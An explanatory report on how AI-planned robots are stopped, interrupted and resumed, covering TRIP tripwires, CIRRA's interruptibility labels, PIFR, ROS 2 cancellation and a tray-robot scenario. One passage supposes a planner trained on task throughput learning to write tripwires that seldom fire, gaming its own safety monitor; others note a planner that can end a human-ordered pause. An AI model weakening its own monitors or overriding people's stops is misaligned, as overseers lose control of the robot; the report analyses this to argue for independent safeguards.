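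The quality of the monitoring also depends on the model that writes it. On 40 of the scenes, Chen and colleagues replaced their usual planner, GPT-6.1-sol, with Claude Opus 5.5. The robot completed almost as many tasks (13 instead of 15) but touched the person in 17 scenes instead of 9. With the conventional planner, which used GPT-6.1-sol, it had touched the person in 13 scenes. Opus wrote about half as many tripwires per episode, which may be part of the reason. A restaurant that updated its planner could therefore end up with a more dangerous robot without changing any safety settings, and the number of completed tasks would give little sign of it.

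The planner might also learn to set loose conditions. TRIP involves no training, so nothing in these experiments rewarded the planner for avoiding interruptions, and Chen and colleagues do not report that it tried to. But if a developer later trained a planner on completed tasks per hour, each firing would slow it down, and it could learn to write tripwires that seldom fire, much as the warehouse robot learned to stay out of the rain. It could do this without disabling anything, because choosing the conditions is part of its job. If it submits an empty program, TRIP restores a default tripwire that fires only when the action ends or after eight seconds, whether or not anyone is nearby.

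A tripwire also gives people no way to command the robot. Its inputs are camera images, distances and the robot's own state. It has no microphone, so a shouted "stop" would have no effect. A raised hand would work only if the planner had set the smaller model to look for one. Once a tripwire has fired, the planner alone controls when the robot moves again. This is acceptable for a pause the planner set up for its own use, but it should not apply to a stop that a person has ordered.

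### Why the robot still needs an independent protective stop

Speed and separation monitoring stops a robot arm before a worker can reach it. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) explains that the method traditionally relies on equipment outside the robot. In a prototype from NIST, the US standards institute, laser scanners tracked people, and a separate safety system stopped and restarted the robot according to a fixed equation for the minimum distance. The program running the robot's task could not affect the equation.

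An engineer can test a system with a fixed trigger before anyone works beside it. TRIP's planner writes about four tripwire programs per episode, so an assessor would have to vouch for programs that have not been written yet.

Timing is a further obstacle. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that a separation distance must allow for the worst-case response of every component in the safety function. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 38 centimetres during TRIP's average check of 0.24 seconds. But TRIP lets a check run for up to four seconds before treating it as a failure, which is long enough for that person to walk 6.4 metres, a distance longer than most kitchens.

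The two kinds of monitoring could work together. An independent scanner would stop the robot whenever a person came within a set distance, which the planner could not change. The planner could also write tripwires that stop the robot for things the scanner cannot detect, such as a plate that has moved or a fridge door that has closed. These tripwires could not override a stop triggered by the scanner.

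This would make the robot less useful. In most RoboHD scenes, the person's place was within 0.9 metres of somewhere the robot needed to stand, and the fixed rule interfered with the robot's work by making it freeze at 0.6 metres. A robot that shares a small kitchen would probably need a different independent safeguard, a limit on contact force, so that it could keep working at arm's length from someone. RoboHD counts every touch as a failure, so its results do not show how many of TRIP's 32 contacts such a limit would have made harmless.

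## A household humanoid given a new instruction mid-task

In the RoboHD kitchens, people got in the robot's way but never asked it for anything. At home, someone is just as likely to ask for a second errand during the first as to get in the way. The new request puts nobody in danger, so the robot doesn't need to stop at once, but it has to decide when to switch errands and what to do about the unfinished one.

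*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planner for this situation and tests it on the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The planner keeps the robot's plan as a list of subtasks. Each entry records the subtask's skill, object, location and status (pending, active or done), along with a label that determines when a new instruction may interrupt it.

### Three labels for interrupting a skill

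The robot may break off a skill labelled "immediate" at any time. It may leave a "safe point" skill only when it reaches the next safe point, for example after putting an item down. It must finish an "uninterruptible" skill before a new instruction can take effect. The choice of label depends on whether halting could leave an object in a hazardous state. The G1 had eight manipulation skills and could walk between two tables:

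| Skill | Label | Reason or safe point |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a table | Immediate | The robot can stop walking at any time |
| Put a block into a basket | Immediate | Halting is harmless |
| Sort items into baskets by colour | Immediate | Halting is harmless |
| Swap the items on two plates | Safe point | After each item is on a plate |
| Put a block into a drawer | Safe point | After opening the drawer, placing the block or closing the drawer |
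| Sort tools into a case | Safe point | After each tool is in its slot |
| Stack cubes | Safe point | After releasing each cube |
| Hang a roll of tape on a rack | Uninterruptible | The robot is holding the tape in line with the peg |
| Put a ball into a hand-held can | Uninterruptible | Letting go would drop the ball or the can |

The active skill's label determines how soon the plan can change. If someone says "Now go to table B" while the robot is opening the drawer, the robot finishes opening the drawer and can then leave. If it is putting the ball into the can, it finishes the whole skill first. The software detects safe points from the gripper's state and a counter that tracks the stages of each skill. A paused skill goes into standby and later resumes from what the cameras show at that point.

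### Four responses to a new instruction

CIRRA responds to a new instruction in one of four ways:

- **Clarify:** ask the person a question, because the action or its location is unclear.
- **Fuse:** fit the new task into a visit that the robot is already going to make.
- **Queue:** do the new task after the existing ones.
- **Preempt:** do the new task as soon as the active skill's label allows, then return to the old one.

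The robot preempts its current task for emergencies and for orders to do something first. When an instruction leaves out a location, CIRRA offers the person a short list of possibilities instead of guessing. "Turn off the lamp too" would prompt a question about which lamp, even if the robot is standing next to one.

None of these responses removes a task, and even preemption only postpones the old work. CIRRA's method handles additional errands, but people also interrupt robots for other reasons. A person who says "leave the yellow ones, I've changed my mind" wants to cancel part of the plan, and the method has no step for that.

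### Where the language model may change the plan

Many earlier planners give a language model the old plan and the new instruction and prompt it to write a new plan. Zhang and colleagues object that the model may drop or reorder steps unrelated to the request. In CIRRA, fixed rules determine which changes are possible, and the language model chooses among them.

One instruction from the robot trials shows how this works. The robot's plan is to walk to table A, put a block into a basket, walk to table B and put a block into a drawer. Suppose it is putting the block into the basket when someone says, "By the way, hang the tape on table B on the rack."

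1. The language model checks that the request matches exactly one skill and names a location. It does, so the robot asks no question.
2. The language model turns the request into a subtask: hang the tape, at table B.
3. The basket skill is "immediate", so the rest of the plan may change at once.
4. The rules divide the plan into segments, each starting with a walk. The first takes place at table A, so CIRRA skips it. The second takes place at table B, so the tape can go there.
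5. If the same subtask were already pending at table B, CIRRA would reuse it. It isn't, so the rules list the two possible positions, before the drawer and after it.
6. The language model checks whether hanging the tape conflicts with anything else in that segment. If it did, CIRRA would look for a later visit to table B.
7. The language model finds no conflict and scores both positions. The expected answer is to hang the tape first, because the rack stands to the left of the drawer and the robot should work from left to right.

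The robot finishes with the basket as planned and hangs the tape without making an extra trip. If the plan had not included a visit to table B, CIRRA would have added one at the end.

The rules greatly reduce the number of possible plans. If a robot has six pending steps and receives a seventh, a model that can reorder everything has 5,040 sequences to choose from. CIRRA's model has only three positions to choose from for the new step if the matching segment contains two tasks, and the six original steps stay in order whichever it picks. But the model still interprets the request, so if it mistakes table B for table A, the new step will go in the wrong place.

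### The text benchmark

Zhang and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 120 short episodes set in a simulated eight-room house. In each, a robot partway through a task receives a new instruction. The correct response is "fuse" in 40 episodes, "queue" in 47, "clarify" in 21 and "preempt" in 12.

Using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, CIRRA chose the correct response in 74.2 per cent of episodes. The best of the replanning methods, Reflexion, which has the model draft, criticise and revise a plan, reached 44.2 per cent, or 53 episodes. That is only slightly better than the 47 a robot would get right by queueing every instruction. The rival methods scored lower than CIRRA partly because some of them output a flat list of steps, which cannot show that a new task belongs to an existing visit, so the scoring program counts some of their attempts to fuse as queueing.

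CIRRA's largest advantage was in fusing tasks into the plan. In the 40 episodes that called for this, it produced a fully correct schedule 75 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the best replanning method. One rival method dropped or reordered pending steps in 84 of the 120 episodes, which CIRRA's rules make impossible.

The benchmark is less demanding than it looks, because an instruction's wording often reveals the correct response. Most episodes come in pairs, one to fuse and one to queue, which are meant to ensure that a method that ignores what the robot is doing gets one of each pair wrong. But in the published list, 36 of the 40 instructions that should be fused contain the word "while", as in "while you're in there", and only two of the 47 that should be queued do. All 12 emergencies contain "now" or "first". A program that preempted on "now" or "first", fused on "while"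 and queued everything else would get 93 episodes right, or 77.5 per cent, without any information about the robot.

Such a program could not place the new task in the plan, and it might do worse on the two paraphrases that accompany each instruction. The program is also easy to write once the answers are known. Still, it suggests that the figures for complete schedules are better evidence for CIRRA than the 74.2 per cent figure.

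A larger language model also narrows the gap. With Qwen3-32B, CIRRA scored 91.6 per cent, while asking the model which of the four responses to choose scored 87.5 per cent. This simpler method produces no schedule, but a developer who only needs the right type of response may gain little from CIRRA's added complexity.

When Zhang and colleagues gave CIRRA a correct interpretation of every instruction, it scored 100 per cent. They also wrote the benchmark's correct answers, following the same principles as CIRRA's rules, so the score confirms that the program follows its rules but not that a household would agree with them. For "The kitchen recycling goes out too", the benchmark requires the robot to ask where "out" is, though many people would expect it to know after the first week.

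### The trials on the G1

The robot trials tested five combinations of tasks 25 times each, for a total of 125 trials. The new instruction arrived at a different point each time, such as while the robot was walking or handling something. CIRRA chose the right response in 95.6 per cent of trials on average, compared with 77.2 per cent for ITP, the strongest competing method. CIRRA's whole schedule was correct in 95.6 per cent of trials, compared with 63.6 per cent for ITP.

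CIRRA interrupted the active skill at the correct moment in every trial, while the three other methods averaged at most 51.6 per cent. This is the most striking result but the least informative, because Zhang and colleagues defined the correct moment by the skill's label. CIRRA uses that label to decide when to interrupt, so it could hardly fail, whereas the other methods ignore labels. Adding the same waiting rule to the other methods would have made the comparison fairer and probably removed most of the difference.

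The result confirms that the software detected the safe points and paused the skills as intended on a real robot, but it is not evidence that the labels were right. If someone had mistakenly labelled the ball-and-can skill "immediate", CIRRA would have dropped the ball and still scored 100 per cent.

The trials excluded attempts in which the robot failed to grasp an object. This is reasonable for a test of planning, but it leaves out a problem with uninterruptible skills, which must finish before the robot can do anything else. If the robot keeps failing to grasp the ball, the skill may never finish, and the person's new instruction has to wait. A household version would need a time limit, after which the robot puts down whatever it is holding and moves on to the new instruction.

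### Systems that change course without labels

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, the company behind the espresso-making robot, instead uses two models. The first chooses a short command based on the scene, such as "pick up one slice of bread", and the second turns the command into movement. The first model chooses again every second, and immediately when the user speaks. When a robot clearing a table had picked up a bowl and the user said "that's not trash", the robot put the bowl back down.

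To teach the first model to handle such remarks, the developers recorded people operating the robots and divided the recordings into skills that mostly lasted one to three seconds. Another model then invented remarks a user might have made just before each skill. In tests on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method, the first model's commands matched the user's wishes over 40 per cent more often than GPT-4o's did in the same role. GPT-4o sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while its gripper was still full.

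Shi and colleagues use no interruptibility labels, so a correction takes effect whatever the robot is holding. This is less of a problem than it would be for CIRRA because the skills are short, and even waiting for one to end would take only a few seconds. Their system can also drop part of a task, which CIRRA cannot. After an order such as "leave it alone", the user signals when the robot may return to its previous command. But nothing outside the models prevents a badly timed change. The tests measured whether the robot understood the user and made progress, but not whether it changed course at a safe moment.

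The idea of protecting some actions from interruption is older than CIRRA. *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in its survey of interruptible robots, describes earlier work that used behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching structure of actions and conditions that the robot checks repeatedly as it works, so it can switch branches when something changes. In *Reactive Task and Motion Planning under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm moved blocks while a person added, removed or shifted them. The software updated the tree without stopping the arm, but if a change affected a running branch that could not be interrupted, it waited for that branch to finish. The person gave no spoken orders, so the robot only had to find a new way to reach the same goal.

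The survey also covers CoBot, a mobile service robot. People could stop it and ask what it was doing, cancel its task, or add another to do immediately or later. Pashangpour and colleagues' own planner replaces all remaining actions whenever a new instruction arrives. This makes cancelling easy, but the new plan could also leave out an errand that nobody cancelled.

A robot could instead choose its response based on whether it is touching an object. *SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to reverse its recent movements if the instruction changes during contact, and otherwise to go straight to the new task. A robot holding a box of biscuits when told to pick up a lemon would first put the box back. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 93.5 per cent of attempts when the change came before contact, but only 50.9 per cent when it came during contact. Contact is easier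 to detect than danger, but reversing isn't always safe either, and it cannot undo some actions, such as pouring water into a glass.

### Telling a learned policy to stop

These systems depend on the policy that moves the arm to follow a new instruction mid-task. *DeRail* (2026) tests this with five learned policies, including π0, which produces the movements in Hi Robot. In simulation, π0 completed the new task in 72.2 per cent of attempts when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but in only 13.3 per cent when it changed after 25. The arm often kept moving towards the old object.

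The training examples probably explain this. In them, a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it, so the policy learns to continue from what the cameras show and relies less on the instruction. Even a policy trained on the instruction "remain still" often kept moving when the experimenters gave it that instruction partway through a task, especially if the gripper was already close to an object.

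*DeRail* proposes a correction that needs no further training. The software computes the policy's movement under the new instruction and under the competing one, then shifts the new movement further in the direction of the difference. Suppose the old instruction would move the gripper 5 centimetres forwards, and the new one 4 centimetres forwards and 1 to the right. The difference is 1 centimetre back and 1 to the right. Adding it once to the new movement gives 3 centimetres forwards and 2 to the right. On a real arm that had to switch from a blue block to a red one after 30 steps, this correction raised π0's successes from 2 to 10 out of 20 attempts.

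Ten successes in 20 would be a poor result for a stop command. Hi Robot's version of π0 may switch more reliably, because its training included short skills and small corrective movements. Even so, a spoken order that reaches the motors only through a learned policy is no substitute for a stop. CIRRA avoids this weakness when it pauses a skill, because it puts the policy into standby instead of sending it an instruction to hold still.

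### A safety stop must ignore the label

A robot that is putting a tennis ball into a can would be sensible to finish before fetching a screwdriver. But the definition of the "uninterruptible" label makes no exception for emergencies, so the robot would also finish before responding to "Grandpa slipped in the bathroom - go check on him now!", which is one of the benchmark's instructions.

Labeling a skill uninterruptible treats dropping the object as worse than any delay. That may be true of a pan of hot oil, but not of a tennis ball. It would be better to give each such skill a quick way to stop, such as setting the held objects on the table, and to let the robot drop harmless things when somebody needs help.

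Stopping to protect a person is separate from handling a new instruction. If a child puts a hand between the ball and the can, the arms must stop at once, even if both objects fall. The safety controller should therefore have no access to the labels. CIRRA could not provide such a stop anyway, because its language model has to match each instruction to a skill, and none of the skills in the trials is "stop". Under the published rules, CIRRA would treat a bare "Stop!" as unclear and ask a question.

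The reasons behind the labels could still help engineers decide how the robot stops. For the ball and the can, it might keep its grippers closed and its arms powered, unless someone's hand is caught. It also has to keep its balance. These choices affect how the robot stops and must not delay the stop.

As with the tray robot, a safety stop can leave the planner's record out of date. If the ball has rolled under the table, CIRRA's list may still show the skill as active and uninterruptible, so a request to pick up the ball would wait for a skill that can no longer finish. After a safety stop, the planner should clear the skill's active status before it accepts new instructions.

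### Who assigns the labels, and what happens when one is wrong

In the trials, the researchers assigned each skill its label in advance, which was manageable for eight skills and two tables. A household robot may have hundreds of skills, some from other companies, and its owner will use them on objects that no developer tried. Halting is harmless when the robot is putting a wooden block into a basket, but less so when it is holding a kitchen knife. CIRRA's format could handle this difference because the label belongs to the subtask, which includes the object. Someone would still have to choose the label for each kind of object, and a language model that did so would be setting the limits on its own plan changes.

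A label that is too strict wastes time, and people whom the robot keeps ignoring may start using the emergency stop for ordinary changes of mind. But an overly permissive label can cause damage, so a cautious developer would choose the stricter one when in doubt. That choice is acceptable only if the label has no effect on safety stops.

A planner can register a robot as stopped while it is still moving, so even a plausible label can be wrong. CIRRA labels walking "immediate" because the robot can supposedly stop at any time. *CoEvolve* (2026) reports a test in which two humanoids were supposed to carry a load 25 centimetres together. The stop command came when the load had moved 19 centimetres. The robots' software accepted the command within about 15 milliseconds, but the load travelled another 47 centimetres. This is a single test, and two robots sharing a load are harder to stop than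 one walking alone.

A point can also be wrongly labeled safe. The drawer skill has a safe point after the drawer opens, so the robot may walk away and leave the drawer open at shin height. Another comes after the robot releases each cube, but the cube may be about to topple. Even when halting is safe, the robot may be holding a block from the sorting task, and its next task may need both hands. The labels cover only whether halting is safe, so the planner also has to check whether the robot is ready to start something else.

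Developers could test the labels by interrupting each skill at many random moments, with a range of objects, and recording what falls, spills or blocks someone's way. People who did not assign the labels should judge the results. The tests should include failed grasps, since people often want to interrupt a robot when it has lost its grip on something.

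## Resuming, replanning or abandoning a task after an interruption

After an interruption, a robot can resume its old task by continuing with the remaining steps, replan it by changing the steps but keeping the goal, or abandon the goal. Interruptibility labels like CIRRA's help a robot leave a task safely. Returning to the task is a separate problem, because by then the robot may be in another room and someone may have moved the things it needs.

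### The PIFR benchmark

*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated buildings to test how a robot returns to a task after an interruption. Its benchmark, PIFR, gives the robot a list of things to find, one per subtask. Partway through, a more urgent instruction arrives. The robot finishes its current subtask, carries out the new instruction, then returns to the next unfinished item.

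Suppose list A is the refrigerator, the bookshelf and the sofa, list B is the cabinet and the sink, and list C is the front door. The benchmark has three patterns of interruption:

| Pattern | Order of lists | What the robot visits |
|---|---|---|
| Single | A, B, A | Refrigerator, cabinet, sink, bookshelf, sofa |
| Repeated | A, B, A, C, A | Refrigerator, cabinet, sink, bookshelf, front door, sofa |
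| Nested | A, B, C, B, A | Refrigerator, cabinet, front door, sink, bookshelf, sofa |

In the nested pattern, the second interruption arrives during the first. The robot resumes the most recently interrupted list first, so it finishes B before returning to A.

When the robot resumes list A in the single pattern, it is standing at the sink. Its old route to the bookshelf started at the refrigerator, and going back there first would waste time. The robot also sees different objects and doorways from the sink. Liu and colleagues therefore define resuming as restoring the robot's place in the list and finding the next target from its current position. A factory arm can keep its old trajectory after a protective stop only because its base has not moved.

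The benchmark repeats the instruction for the next unfinished subtask when the robot resumes. PIFR therefore tests whether the robot can find the bookshelf again, but not whether a planner would retain the goal of going there.

### What the robots achieved

PIFR has 80,417 episodes, 74,223 for training and 6,194 for testing. About 80 per cent of the training episodes have a single interruption, and the rest are split almost equally between repeated and nested interruptions. Liu and colleagues built the episodes from three older benchmarks that specify targets differently. PIFR-SG3D uses descriptions of particular objects, PIFR-OVON uses object categories, and PIFR-GOAT uses categories, descriptions or pictures.

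A subtask succeeds if the robot ends within 25 centimetres of a place from which it can view the target. PIFR has an overall success rate and separate rates for the first subtask of an inserted list and the first subtask of a resumed list. The table compares MTU3D, the strongest existing method tested, with Liu and colleagues' method, PIFR-Rank. It covers single interruptions and kinds of target that appeared in training.

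| Test | Method | All subtasks | Start of inserted list | Start of resumed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIFR-SG3D | MTU3D | 22.6% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| PIFR-SG3D | PIFR-Rank | 26.7% | 22.5% | 31.4% |
| PIFR-OVON | MTU3D | 49.6% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| PIFR-OVON | PIFR-Rank | 51.7% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| PIFR-GOAT | MTU3D | 52.8% | 47.4% | 61.1% |
| PIFR-GOAT | PIFR-Rank | 50.0% | 44.9% | 58.2% |

On PIFR-OVON, PIFR-Rank did better than MTU3D overall but about seven percentage points worse at resuming. The separate measures are useful because a single score would have hidden this difference.

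MTU3D succeeded more often when resuming than overall, possibly because the robot had seen more of the building by then. These results therefore don't suggest that resuming is unusually hard. Liu and colleagues report no uninterrupted runs of the same lists, so it is unclear how much the interruptions reduced performance.

Later returns sometimes succeeded more often than earlier ones. With repeated interruptions, PIFR-Rank's success rate fell from 32.5 per cent at the first return to 17.5 per cent at the second on PIFR-SG3D, but rose from 44 to 66 per cent on PIFR-GOAT. With nested interruptions on PIFR-SG3D, it succeeded in 1.9 per cent of returns to the inner list and 24.5 per cent of returns to the outer one. Those percentages are consistent with 1 and 13 successes in 53 attempts each, so some of the differences are based on few episodes.

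### How the ranking method works

At each decision, the robot has a set of candidates, which are objects it has seen and openings to areas it has not explored. A network scores how well each candidate fits the instruction. PIFR-Rank changes only how this network learns. First, it labels each candidate as right or wrong. Second, it adds a penalty when the best right candidate does not beat the best wrong one by a clear margin:

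penalty = max(0, 0.5 − best right score + best wrong score)

If the bookshelf scores 2.0 and a wardrobe scores 1.8, the penalty is 0.5 − 2.0 + 1.8 = 0.3. Third, decisions made when resuming a list count three times as much as other decisions.

Liu and colleagues added these changes one at a time and averaged the results over the three tests and three patterns:

| Training | All subtasks | Start of inserted list | Start of resumed list |
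|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.0% | 31.3% | 40.8% |
| With right and wrong labels | 39.8% | 33.5% | 44.9% |
| With the ranking penalty as well | 39.3% | 34.4% | 43.1% |
| With extra weight on resuming as well | 39.2% | 35.3% | 45.0% |

Nearly all the improvement in resuming tasks came from the labels. The ranking penalty lowered the score for resuming, and the extra weight brought it back to about its level before the penalty.

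PIFR interrupts the robot only between subtasks, so it does not test a stop in mid-motion. Its subtasks involve only finding things, so the robot is never holding an object such as a tray when the new instruction arrives. The user also always still wants the original tasks done. A restaurant robot that did well on PIFR could still fail after an ordinary press of the stop button.

### Cancelling a skill in ROS 2

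A planner that changes course needs a way to end one skill and start another. In ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, long-running skills are usually "actions". Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) describe how one program, the client, sends a goal such as "drive to table 6" to another program, the server, which carries it out and reports progress. An AI planner would normally act as the client. Cancelling a goal works like this:

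1. The planner sends a cancel request with the goal's ID.
2. The server accepts or rejects the request. According to ROS 2's *action_msgs/srv/CancelGoal Service*, the request also fails if the goal does not exist or has already ended.
3. If the server accepts, the goal becomes "canceling". The code running the skill can check for this with a function listed in ROS's *Class ServerGoalHandleBase*.
4. That code ends the skill. It may carry out some closing steps first, such as lowering a tray.
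5. The server reports the final status. ROS's *GoalStatus* defines "canceled" as ended after a client's request and "aborted" as ended by the server without one.

An accepted cancel request does not mean that the robot has stopped, so the planner should wait for the final status. Even the final status is weak evidence, because when another program shuts down the server in Nav2, the main navigation package for ROS 2, the server waits half a second by default and then marks its goals as ended, even if the code running the skill has not finished. According to ROS 2's *About Actions*, a server should react to cancel requests, but an engineer has to write the code that does so. Cancelling is meant for managing tasks, so the robot still needs a stop circuit to protect people.

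ROS 2 has no "paused" status for a goal. To resume a cancelled delivery, the planner has to send a new goal with a new ID. It should also collect the old goal's result promptly, because the server may discard results after a set time. A planner that restarts an hour after a stop might find no record of how the skill ended.

### Preempting a skill

Preempting replaces one goal with another without a separate cancel request. Nav2's *simple_action_server.hpp* contains the code for this. Suppose the robot is driving to table 6 when the planner sends the goal "drive to the terrace":

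1. The server puts the new goal in a pending slot and records that a replacement is waiting.
2. The navigation code checks for a replacement and accepts it.
3. The server marks the old goal as aborted, returns an empty result for it and makes the terrace the current goal.

The server keeps no copy of the old goal, so the robot will not go back to table 6 unless the planner has saved that goal and sends it again. The pending slot also holds only one goal. If a third goal arrives before the second has started, the server ends the second without running it. For PIFR's nested pattern, the planner would have to keep its own list of interrupted tasks.

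A goal that fails, for example because a chair blocked the way, also gets the status "aborted". The older ROS 1 avoided this confusion by marking a replaced goal as "preempted", according to ROS's *actionlib::SimpleActionServer Class Template Reference*. A planner that retries every aborted goal could send the robot to table 6 again and replace the trip to the terrace. The planner should therefore record which goals it replaced on purpose.

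A similar problem arises if someone cancels the trip to table 6 while the trip to the terrace is still pending. The server ends the first goal and can then start the second, so an order to stop everything has to cancel both.

### Halting a behaviour tree

Nav2 chooses its skills with a behaviour tree, which repeatedly sends a signal called a tick down its branches. Each skill that receives a tick returns a status of running, success or failure. Halting a running skill returns it to idle. ROS's *BT::StatefulActionNode Class Reference* lists three functions that an engineer writes for such a skill. The first runs when an idle skill starts, the second while the skill is running, and the third when something halts it. The third is a convenient place to clean up, for example by cancelling the goal the skill sent to the navigation server.

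A halted skill is idle, so the next tick starts it from the beginning. A "carry the tray to the table" skill might then reach for a tray on the kitchen counter while the robot is already holding one. The start function should first check what is in the gripper.

Stopping a behavior tree's ticks and resuming them later may not pause the robot in between. One user explained on GitHub that this had failed to pause a robot's mission because the servers the tree had called kept working on their goals. A robot paused this way could still drive all the way to table 6.

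Nav2 has a component designed for pausing. It can have up to four branches, and on the tray robot they might work as follows:

1. The main branch delivers the glasses.
2. When a pause request arrives, a second branch stops the wheels and levels the tray.
3. While the robot waits, a third branch displays a message for the staff.
4. When a resume request arrives, a fourth branch checks the glasses. If the check succeeds, the main branch starts again.

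Nav2's pause-resume controller sensibly accepts a pause request even while the fourth branch is running, but refuses a resume request until the pause is complete. However, *pause_resume_controller.cpp* shows that the controller handles requests only when it receives a tick, so a frozen behavior tree cannot pause. The code also does not check who sent a resume request, so a planner that can reach that service can end a pause that a person ordered.

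If the fourth branch finds that a glass is missing, the component reports failure and resets to the "resumed" state. If the rest of the tree then sends it another tick, the main branch runs and the robot continues the delivery. Nav2's documentation suggests retrying a failed branch a few times, which may help with a faulty camera reading but not with a missing glass. The engineer therefore has to make the surrounding tree keep the robot still and call somebody when the check fails.

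### Checkpoints and repeated checks

The pause component resets its branches at every pause and resume request, so a robot that should not start over needs a checkpoint, a saved record of its progress. Nav2 contributors discussed on GitHub whether the navigator should return its state to the application when it pauses and get it back when it resumes, or store the state itself so that the application does not have to manage it.

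The first option seems better for the tray robot. The navigator has a record of the places it has visited, but only the application is likely to have the information that a guest has cancelled the order. The application should write the checkpoint to permanent storage in case the computer also loses power. A useful record would include the instruction, who gave it and when, the completed steps, the reason for the stop and what the robot was holding. The robot must check again what it is holding, because a waiter may have taken the tray since the record was written.

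Such a check works only if the software runs it at the right time. In an example from ROS's documentation, a robot checks its battery and then drives to a place. A plain sequence checks the battery once and then starts the drive. A "reactive" sequence ticks all its parts from first to last (Faconti, 2025, *reactive_sequence.h File Reference*), so it checks the battery again while the robot is driving.

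An engineer can also attach a precondition directly to a skill. Since a July 2023 change listed in ROS's release notes, the behaviour-tree library has not checked preconditions on a skill that is already running. If the tree halts the skill, the skill becomes idle and the library checks the precondition again at the next start. But a skill still counts as running if the tree only stops ticking, even for ten minutes, and it can then continue without a check. A condition such as "all the glasses are on the tray" therefore belongs in a reactive sequence, or in a check that always runs before the robot resumes.

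The check can also rely on outdated information. The same library lets a skill read when a value last changed. The robot should ignore any camera or gripper reading from before the stop, because glasses may have fallen since then.

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) call this part of the problem procedural safety, which means keeping the steps in order, their preconditions true and the task in a state from which the robot can recover. They warn that an early error can stay hidden until a later step involves contact. For instance, a glass that shifted to the edge of the tray during a hard stop may fall only when the robot lowers the tray at the table.

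### Undoing partial work and handing over

A robot sometimes has to undo a task before it can do anything else. Pashangpour and colleagues review another team's system that detects when a person corrects an instruction, replaces the goal and, where necessary, generates steps to undo what the robot has done. In an online study, people looked at pictures of a scene and chose the object or destination they thought the correction meant. The system's choice matched theirs in most cases. This is evidence that the system interpreted the corrections correctly, but it does not establish that the undo steps would be safe on a real robot.

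A planner should work out undo steps from the current state of the room instead of reversing its earlier movements. If the robot took a tray from the counter and a waiter has since put a hot pan in that spot, the robot can't put the tray back there.

When the robot cannot make its surroundings safe or work out what people want, it should hand over to a person. Kim and colleagues count any state in which continuing autonomously is "no longer justifiable" as a safety failure. Nav2 has components for starting and cancelling assisted remote control, according to the file list in ROS's *nav2_behavior_tree*. A handover can therefore be a skill in a behavior tree, with a beginning and an end. When it ends, the robot is wherever the person left it, so the planner has to find its goal again, as in PIFR, and check which steps the person has already completed.

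### Five questions after the tray robot stops

The robot carrying glasses to table 6 has stopped halfway. Before it moves, the staff and the software should answer five questions, in this order:

1. **Why did it stop?** The software knows which device triggered the stop, but a person who pressed a button has to supply the reason. If the robot may have hit someone, it must stay still until a person has checked, because moving can make an injury worse, as it did when a Cruise driverless taxi moved again after a collision.
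2. **Are the glasses still held?** The robot compares new readings from its camera and gripper with the checkpoint. If a glass is missing or the readings disagree, it calls a waiter.
3. **Is anyone near?** The independent scanner answers this, and the planner cannot overrule it. A waiter also looks for anyone the scanner might miss.
4. **Does the instruction still stand?** The planner checks for cancellations and for the deadline. After an emergency stop or a long wait, it asks a person.
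5. **Who authorises movement?** After an emergency stop, a person must reset and restart the robot. After a guest has merely walked past, the risk assessment may allow an automatic restart.

The answer to the third question can change while people deal with the others, so the scanner must keep checking before and after the robot starts moving. The planner may recommend what to do next, but it should have no access to the reset or start command.

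Three different stops lead to three different outcomes:

| Question | Resume | Replan | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it stop? | A guest crossed its path | The manager paused it because the guests had moved to the terrace | A waiter pressed the emergency stop as glasses slid off the tray |
| Are the glasses held? | Yes, all of them | Yes, all of them | No, three are on the floor |
| Is anyone near? | No, the guest has gone | A waiter is beside it and steps clear | A waiter is sweeping up, then steps clear |
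| Does the instruction stand? | Yes | The guests still want the glasses, but in another place | No, the manager cancels it |
| Who authorises movement? | The safety system, if the risk assessment allows it | The waiter, after entering the new destination | The waiter, after taking the tray and resetting the stop |
| What does the robot do? | Finds a route to table 6 from where it is | Drops table 6 and plans a route to the terrace | Drives back to the kitchen empty |

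In the third case, the robot still needs a new objective. Without one, it would block the dining room after the waiter took the tray.

### When the old objective should lapse

A restart does not by itself renew an instruction. If a waiter presses start only to move the robot out of the way, the planner should not take this as permission to finish the delivery. The old objective should lapse as soon as one of these things happens:

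- someone in charge of the task cancels or replaces it
- something it depends on is gone, such as the glasses or the guests
- its deadline passes
- someone presses the emergency stop, unless a person confirms the objective before the restart

The deadline for an interrupted task should run from when the person gave the instruction, not from the latest interruption. Suppose a request for napkins interrupts a robot's delivery, and a spill then interrupts fetching the napkins. The delivery is the last task to resume and the one most likely to be out of date.

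A robot should keep its objective after an ordinary protective stop. Otherwise staff would have to repeat the order every time a guest walked past, and they would soon confirm it without thinking.

Confirming the task after an emergency stop can be quick. A screen could show "Glasses to table 6" with a choice to keep or cancel the task, and the waiter would then press start as a separate step. A busy waiter may still choose "keep" without reading the task. If the robot has been stopped for a long time, the screen could require the waiter to enter the table number instead.

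When an objective lapses, the software has to remove it everywhere, which includes cancelling the current goal and any pending one and marking the checkpoint as closed. A planner based on a language model may also have the old instruction in its conversation history and could call the skill again. Telling the planner about the cancellation will probably prevent this, but a check outside the planner is safer. Each goal could carry the ID of the objective it serves, and the software below the planner could reject any goal whose objective has lapsed. The goal's own ID would not be enough, because ROS 2 uses a new one for each retry.

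## The Cruise taxi that moved again after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Without instructions from any person, it braked to a halt and then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later with her underneath it.

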